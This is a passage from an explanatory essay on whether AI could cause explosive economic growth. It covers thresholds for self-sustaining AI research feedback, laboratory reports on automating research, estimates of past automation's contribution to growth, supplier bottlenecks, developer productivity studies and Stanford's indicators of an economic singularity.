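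Some software improvements may also help only as models grow. Hans Gundlach and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that the efficiency of the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year over the same period, these rates would imply $r$ values of about 0.8 and 0.4. A laboratory's software might therefore improve more slowly once its computing power stopped growing, which is when the feedback loop was supposed to sustain progress.

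### Data and judgement

Data could run short for a different reason. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to provide useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

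AI research suits automated trial and error better than most fields, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier. Sources disagree about how much data limits AI progress. Beren Millidge has argued that most progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data, while an earlier study found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data. If Millidge is right, AI that can produce good training data and practice problems would relieve the data bottleneck, while faster code alone would not.

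Human judgement is harder to measure. Researchers often call it taste, meaning a sense of which questions and approaches are promising. The published evidence that AI has taste is mixed. In one large comparison, reviewers rated AI's research ideas favourably compared with people's. But another team let AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

If only people have good research taste, it is a weak link like any other human task, and Benjamin Jones's formula applies. If AI's taste becomes much better than any person's, the usual estimates could be too low, because each experiment would yield more information. Tadepalli's model omits this possibility because it treats superhuman taste only as higher efficiency at one task.

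### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling every bottleneck separately. They ask how much a better AI system speeds up research in practice, whatever the reasons. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first quantity is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which estimates $r$. They set it to 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the third quantity at about 6.5. The second, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the gain in research effort from one more point on the index. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

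To see whether it does, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain.

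The true figure may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% a point. Faster engineers also don't speed up the experiments. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research costs and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

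However, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the return has risen recently. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

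The conclusion also depends on the first quantity. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has since estimated a tenfold annual improvement when every part of model development is included. With that figure, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. However, OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower and the threshold is higher. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable but fairly weak conclusion from the evidence.

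Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose a model's total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process starts out using half the compute, cutting its use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other process. Some programs also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI helps most with improvements that are easy to check.

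### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on automation inside AI laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025, and that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, and the company also reports that its staff felt only about four times as productive.

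In Anthropic's broader measure, Claude "leads" a piece of work if it needs only high-level human supervision to complete it. Chan and colleagues report that Claude led 1% of research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it has not published the categories or their ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the 26% includes the hardest parts of the work.

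Taken at face value, 26% has a modest direct effect. If AI did that share of tasks infinitely well, σ were 0.61 and people moved to the rest, research capacity would roughly double. (AI also helps with many tasks that it doesn't lead, which this leaves out.)

The share of work that Claude leads matters less than how quickly that share is growing. The share it does not lead fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of about 50% a year. If 46% of that is due to better software, as Tadepalli assumes for METR's tests, software alone is automating about 27% of the remaining work each year. The requirement at σ = 0.61 was 28%, so on this measure capability is about at the threshold rather than three times above it, and could be as serious a constraint as efficiency. Five months of one company's self-reported data can't establish that, and leading a task is a stricter standard than being able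 to do it. But the data do suggest that the tests exaggerate how quickly real research tasks are automated.

Other results from the laboratories are similarly mixed. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model chose better next steps in AI research than the company's own researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is evidence about whether human judgement will remain a bottleneck. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They also ask governments to require standard reports, including on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

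### From faster AI research to faster growth

A software explosion need not raise output much. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the software loop can accelerate even if AI has no effect on output, because the loop needs only AI that is good at improving AI. They distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that the rest of the economy would pay for. Systems could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while improving only slowly at work where success is hard to define or takes months to observe.

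They express this as an extra term in the condition. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

$$\text{strength of the software loops}+\frac{d\ln\varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\ln A}>1,$$

where $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. If this response weakens as software improves, the extra term is negative. With loops of strength 1.2 and an extra term of −0.3, the total is 0.9. Software then improves faster and faster while progress in everything else slows down. Narrow progress could also spill over. For instance, a system trained only to improve its own software might discover a way to learn new jobs from very few examples.

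Even if broad capabilities accelerate, the bottlenecks of the wider economy still apply, and free cognitive work would directly raise output by only about half at σ = 0.5. Chan and colleagues, who take a software explosion very seriously, accept that even superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much, because physical experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

Higher output could also accelerate AI without a software explosion, by funding more chips. If the computing power used to train AI grows in step with output, this loop from capability to output to chips and back requires each point on the capabilities index to raise output by about 15%. At that rate, the 16 points gained since early 2025 would have made the world economy about twelve times as large. It has actually grown by a few percent, from all causes combined.

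The loop is much stronger for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues put AI companies' revenue growth at around threefold a year, which would give less than a sixfold rise over those 16 points, still short of twelvefold. But the companies pay for most of their computing power with investors' money, so for now the loop depends more on what investors expect AI to earn than on what it has already added to output.

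## What past automation and AI so far show

Machines have done some of people's thinking for decades, so past growth offers a partial test of each position. If human thinking is the main bottleneck and computers gradually relieve it, growth should have risen as computers improved. If many essential tasks limit growth together, computing should have become much cheaper without speeding up growth. If machines take over the bottlenecks one after another, growth could have stayed steady while machines did a growing share of the tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's view, that all human labour is the bottleneck, predicts very little about these decades, because investment still could not increase the number of workers.

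### Better computers, steady growth

Computers have improved enormously since the 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has since 1880, and only about 3% of income in American business goes to computers, as Jones and Tonetti found.

An input can earn a small share of income and still matter for growth. Its direct contribution is roughly its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. If the amount of computing grew by 20% a year, a share of 3% to 4% would add 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. Growth might therefore have been considerably slower without computers. Jones raises the possibility that all the great inventions since electricity kept growth from falling, and AI may simply be the next one to do so.

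By the same rule, doubling the amount of computing every year would add less than 3 percentage points to growth, with computing earning 4% of income. To produce explosive growth of 30% directly, computing would have to earn a much larger share of income than it ever has.

Vinding sees this record as evidence against Model 1, but he accepts that it does not rule out a narrower version, in which growth takes off only once machines outdo people at particular skills, such as planning or writing code. He doubts this version too, partly because making better hardware depends on the hardware people already have.

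The record is good evidence that replacing some human thinking does not speed up growth, but much weaker evidence about the effect of replacing nearly all of it. The narrower version is easier to test now than when Vinding wrote, because AI now writes a great deal of code.

### Slower growth since the 1960s

The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% a year in the 2010s. Vinding thinks the fall is more striking when measured over doublings of the economy instead of years. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, yet growth is slower now than it was then. Before 1960, in the estimates he uses, three doublings had always brought faster growth. The three doublings before the Industrial Revolution took from 600 BC to 1715.

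The usual reply is that population growth slowed. World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s and about 1.2% in the 2010s, which directly lowered output growth by 0.8 percentage points. The indirect effect could be larger, because adding fewer people also means adding fewer ideas. In the earlier growth model, each point of workforce growth supports 2.25 points of output growth in the long run. If workforce growth fell by 0.8 points, output growth would fall by 1.8 points, which is most of the actual slowdown in output growth.

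This calculation probably overstates the effect of population. The model takes many decades to reach a steady growth rate, and the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. Some of the growth in the 1960s also came from countries such as Japan catching up after the war. Vinding agrees that population matters but thinks people have also used up many one-off opportunities. He cites an estimate by Charles Jones that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American growth since the 1950s, and most of the rest came from gains that can't be repeated.

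Slowing growth is compatible with a later explosion. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that the world economy would be growing by about 1.4% a year by 2100, a rate that doubles it in about 50 years. He also gave a more than 10% chance of explosive growth. Both forecasts follow from the same theory, depending on whether AI replaces the missing people. Vinding calls each of his observations weak evidence. Based on all of them, he puts the chance that self-improving AI makes the economy double in under a year at less than 20%, but that would be a much faster explosion than 30% annual growth.

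### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure what automation has contributed. They start from productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional machines and workers do not explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. In their model,

$$\text{productivity growth}=b+s_K\,(g_{machines}-g_{people}),$$

where $s_K$ is capital's share of income and the two growth rates describe how fast machines and people get better at their tasks. The baseline, $b$, is the improvement in people plus everything else that affects productivity, such as how well the economy allocates its resources.

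To find $b$, they take the growth in labour's measured productivity and subtract the boost from automation, as in the earlier check on σ. At σ = 0.3, that leaves

$$b=2.3\%-\frac{1.7\%}{1-0.3}\approx-0.1\%.$$

So the baseline contributes nothing, and all of the 1.2% must come from machines improving faster than people. Because capital's share averaged only 0.35, machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

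Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines and people still improved at their actual rates. Machines would have become extremely cheap at their old tasks, and by 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42%. Further progress in machines would hardly have mattered, and productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

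| Sector | Year automation stops | Growth lost at σ = 0.1 | Growth lost at σ = 0.3 | Growth lost at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The losses are larger for business as a whole than for the sectors, partly because automation stops 37 years earlier for business as a whole than for most sectors.

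The answer also depends on what counts as automation, because in the model a firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, but a lot if it counts as new for decades. The 87% includes all later improvements to machines in tasks they took over after 1950.

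The weakest part of the calculation is the automation rate, which comes from an AI tool's classification of tasks. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The published instructions for the motor industry include a request to consider what fraction of farms had automated a task, presumably left over from the instructions for agriculture.

The result depends heavily on the measured automation rate. If the true rate is half the measured one, the baseline rises to 1.1% a year and the machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't report what the 87% would become in this case, but with a 0.1-point advantage, stopping automation might have lowered annual growth by as little as 0.04 percentage points.

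The rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, with the 1950 figure unchanged. An error of that size is hard to rule out, because the share depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks. A list that split mechanised assembly into ten tasks and counted management as one would give a higher share than a list that counted assembly as one task and split management into ten.

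These figures are lower bounds because they assume that the tasks firms automated took at least as much labour as the average remaining task. If firms mainly automated tasks that took much more labour, the true advantage of machines could be larger. The estimates have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk, put automation's contribution at around half of growth and the machines' advantage at 5 points a year. It is reasonable to believe that automation contributed a lot to past growth, but the 87% figure is not a reliable measurement.

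The calculation also assumes weak links, so it can't confirm them. If σ were 1, then without new automation, capital's share would have stayed the same and better machines would have kept raising productivity. Stopping automation would probably also have changed research, because inventors would have had more reason to improve machines at the tasks they already did or to make people more productive.

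If the result is roughly right, it supports both the weak-link view and the view that machines take over bottlenecks in turn. It would mean that growth came from giving machines new tasks, and that making them better at old ones was not enough. It would also mean that past growth was steady because automation moved at a fairly steady pace, and that faster automation would bring faster growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* adds that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data cannot take account of what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years.

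### Industries held back by their suppliers

In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) look for bottlenecks between industries. They argue that a new product often needs several inputs to improve at once. A better car, for example, needs better batteries and tyres as well as better software. If software improves quickly while batteries stay the same, batteries become the bottleneck.

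They tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, comparing each industry's productivity growth with the average and variance of its suppliers' productivity growth. Suppose one industry has two suppliers that both improve by 2% a year, and another has one supplier that improves by 4% and one that doesn't improve. The averages are the same, but the second industry should innovate less. They found that doubling the variance was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points lower.

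The variance rose over the period, largely because electronics and information technology improved quickly. They estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. The leading bottlenecks they identify include pharmaceuticals, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors. They also calculate that slightly slower progress in the ten fastest industries, with correspondingly faster progress in the slower half, would have added 1.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in manufacturing.

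Some outside event could have affected suppliers and their customers together, so Acemoglu and colleagues used technological progress in other countries to predict the variance among American suppliers, and got similar results. They found the same pattern in patents, where industries and firms are less likely to patent when the fields they draw on advance unevenly.

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, are not convinced that uneven innovation among suppliers harms growth. They note that the productivity data look very different from other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven innovation seemed, if anything, to be good for growth. They conclude that the harm is an "intriguing conjecture" that falls "short of proven fact". Their result doesn't refute the original finding, because less detailed data could hide bottlenecks inside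 broad industries. But a relationship that changes sign between datasets is weak evidence that uneven innovation either harms or helps growth.

Even if the finding holds, it does not imply that growth will stay slow. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the study's prediction, "perhaps even rash", that productivity will take off rapidly once the lagging industries catch up. AI would make innovation more uneven if it mainly improved software, but more even if it helped people develop better drugs, chemicals and connectors.

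### More code than people can use

The best evidence so far on AI itself comes from software development, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The AI tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

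The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because by the time of the study many developers who did not appear to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

| Stage of the work | Amount compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
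| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort the next stage needs. At that elasticity, if writing code made up half the cost of a release, an unlimited supply of free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%.

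This is unusually direct evidence for weak links, but the estimated elasticity may be too low. Developers can put far more into each release without releasing more often, so counting releases could miss some of the gain. The 17-fold rise in lines of code surely overstates the useful work, since AI can write more code than a task needs. The developers also did not adopt the tools at random. Demirer and colleagues matched them on earlier activity and ran the same analysis on tools that do not use AI, which makes it less likely that the results reflect people adopting AI when they were about to get busy.

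The same data contain some evidence that the bottleneck moves. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. With agents, which also help at later stages, the gain in releases tripled to 30%. But only about a sixth of the extra coding reached a release with agents, compared with more than a quarter with autocomplete alone.

Users seem to be another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of four large app stores and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps get almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or whether people need time to discover them. They cite a similar case in publishing, where new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

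*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a single company that told its developers to use AI to double their output. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose as developers gained experience with the tools, and pull requests per developer approached double only ten months later. The added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days.

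Human reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. One can read this as a bottleneck that the company automated within months, as the successive-automation view predicts. But if automated reviewers miss errors that people used to catch, the company has only put off dealing with those errors. The rollout also wasn't randomised, since developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

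Both studies measure how well AI's output makes up for a shortage of human effort while most of the organisation stays the same. Over several years, companies could hire more reviewers, move programmers into testing, or build software that needs less checking, so the elasticity over a decade is probably higher than 0.25. Software may also be a poor guide to other work. Its coding stage is unusually easy to automate, which makes the later stages look like tighter bottlenecks than they would if AI had improved every stage at a similar pace.

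### Why a slow start fits more than one view

Gains like these would barely show in national statistics. Software is about 2% of American output, so producing 30% more of it would raise output by about 0.6%. Spread over two years, that adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which is easy to miss among the economy's usual ups and downs.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated in July 2026, finds American output growing at around its historical average. Productivity per worker and overall productivity also show no departure from recent levels. This is evidence against the view that AI would have transformed the economy by now. It is only weak evidence about the next decade or two, because all the positions that treat tasks as complements predict small gains at first.

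To see why, suppose σ is 0.3 and all human tasks are equally important. Suppose also that each year machines take over 5% of today's human tasks and become infinitely productive at them, and that displaced workers do not move to other tasks. The ceiling formula then gives the growth from automation.

| Period | Share of tasks left to people at the end | Annual growth from automation |
|---|---|---|
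| Years 1–5 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Years 6–10 | 50% | 3.5% |
| Years 11–15 | 25% | 6.1% |
| Years 16–19 | 5% | 19% |

The results here are the same for the first 19 years whether or not machines ever take over the last 5% of tasks. Similarly, the three endings in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation look alike for decades.

Even in this example, growth starts out faster than it has in the data. An extra 2.5 percentage points of growth a year would be obvious, and nothing like it has appeared. So either AI has taken over far less than 5% of human work a year, or it does that work much less than infinitely well, or both. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. It is hardest to reconcile with forecasts of a very fast start, such as Epoch AI's default simulation, in which growth is 23% in 2027.

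### Signs that would separate the positions

Other measures might change before growth does, and the economist William Nordhaus proposed several. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he defined a singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because computing and AI keep improving. He argued that the key question was how well information, meaning computers and software, can substitute for conventional inputs. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near, and he reached the same conclusion in the final version, published in 2021.

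Nordhaus listed six signs: capital that easily replaces labour, faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, more capital relative to output, a rising share of information technology within capital, and more productivity growth that official statistics miss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept the signs on productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of capital. It dropped the signs on how easily capital replaces labour and on productivity growth missing from official statistics, because they are hard to measure regularly.

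It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. Nordhaus expected it to rise as machines became plentiful. But an economy that grows by building machines needs each machine to produce a lot, which implies a low ratio. If it reinvested half its output and 5% of its machines wore out each year, growth of 30% would require capital worth only about 1.4 years of output, compared with 2.5 years in Jones and Tonetti's model.

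Stanford tracks twelve indicators of an economic transformation. As of July 2026, it rates two as strong evidence: capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. It rates four as mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, computing equipment as a share of all equipment, and software's weight relative to research. The other six, including all three measures of output and productivity growth, are neutral. Overall, Stanford sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

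The two strong ratings are weaker than they sound. To rate an indicator, Stanford fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates the values expected if that trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. An indicator can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise at its old pace, as both of the strong ones have. Capital's share in Jones and Tonetti's data rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before companies made much use of modern AI.

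Capital's share of income is still worth watching, especially if it starts to rise faster. But Jones and Tonetti's simulations show that a steady share would not rule out explosive growth, and a rising share could also have ordinary causes, such as companies gaining market power.

A more specific indicator is capital's share of spending on a product, counted across the whole supply chain. If someone spends \$100 on electronics, some of the money pays workers at the manufacturer, its suppliers and their suppliers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Stanford calculates capital's share. If it reached 100%, machines could make more machines without human work. Erdil and Besiroglu's case and Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could build both depend on this condition. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is also flat,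 and lower than it was earlier this century. So far, there is no sign that labour is ceasing to be a bottleneck in the production of machines.

Prices could provide a more direct way to distinguish the weak-link view from successive automation. While only people can do a task, its price tends to rise with wages. Once machines take it over and keep improving, its price should start to fall relative to other prices. If people remain essential in nursing, construction and childcare, those services should keep getting more expensive relative to whatever AI produces. If machines take over the bottlenecks in turn, the relative prices of lagging services should start to fall one after another. Taxi rides may be an early test, since driving took so long to automate. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research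 agency.

Computing's share of income offers a similar test. It should fall, as it did after 2000, if computing gets cheaper faster than it takes on new work, and rise if AI gives computers new tasks quickly enough. Computing equipment has recently returned to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, which fits the second case. But that figure measures how much equipment companies own, not how much income it earns. Companies are also buying chips partly because of what they expect AI to do, so their spending could rise well before AI relieves any bottleneck, or even if it never does.
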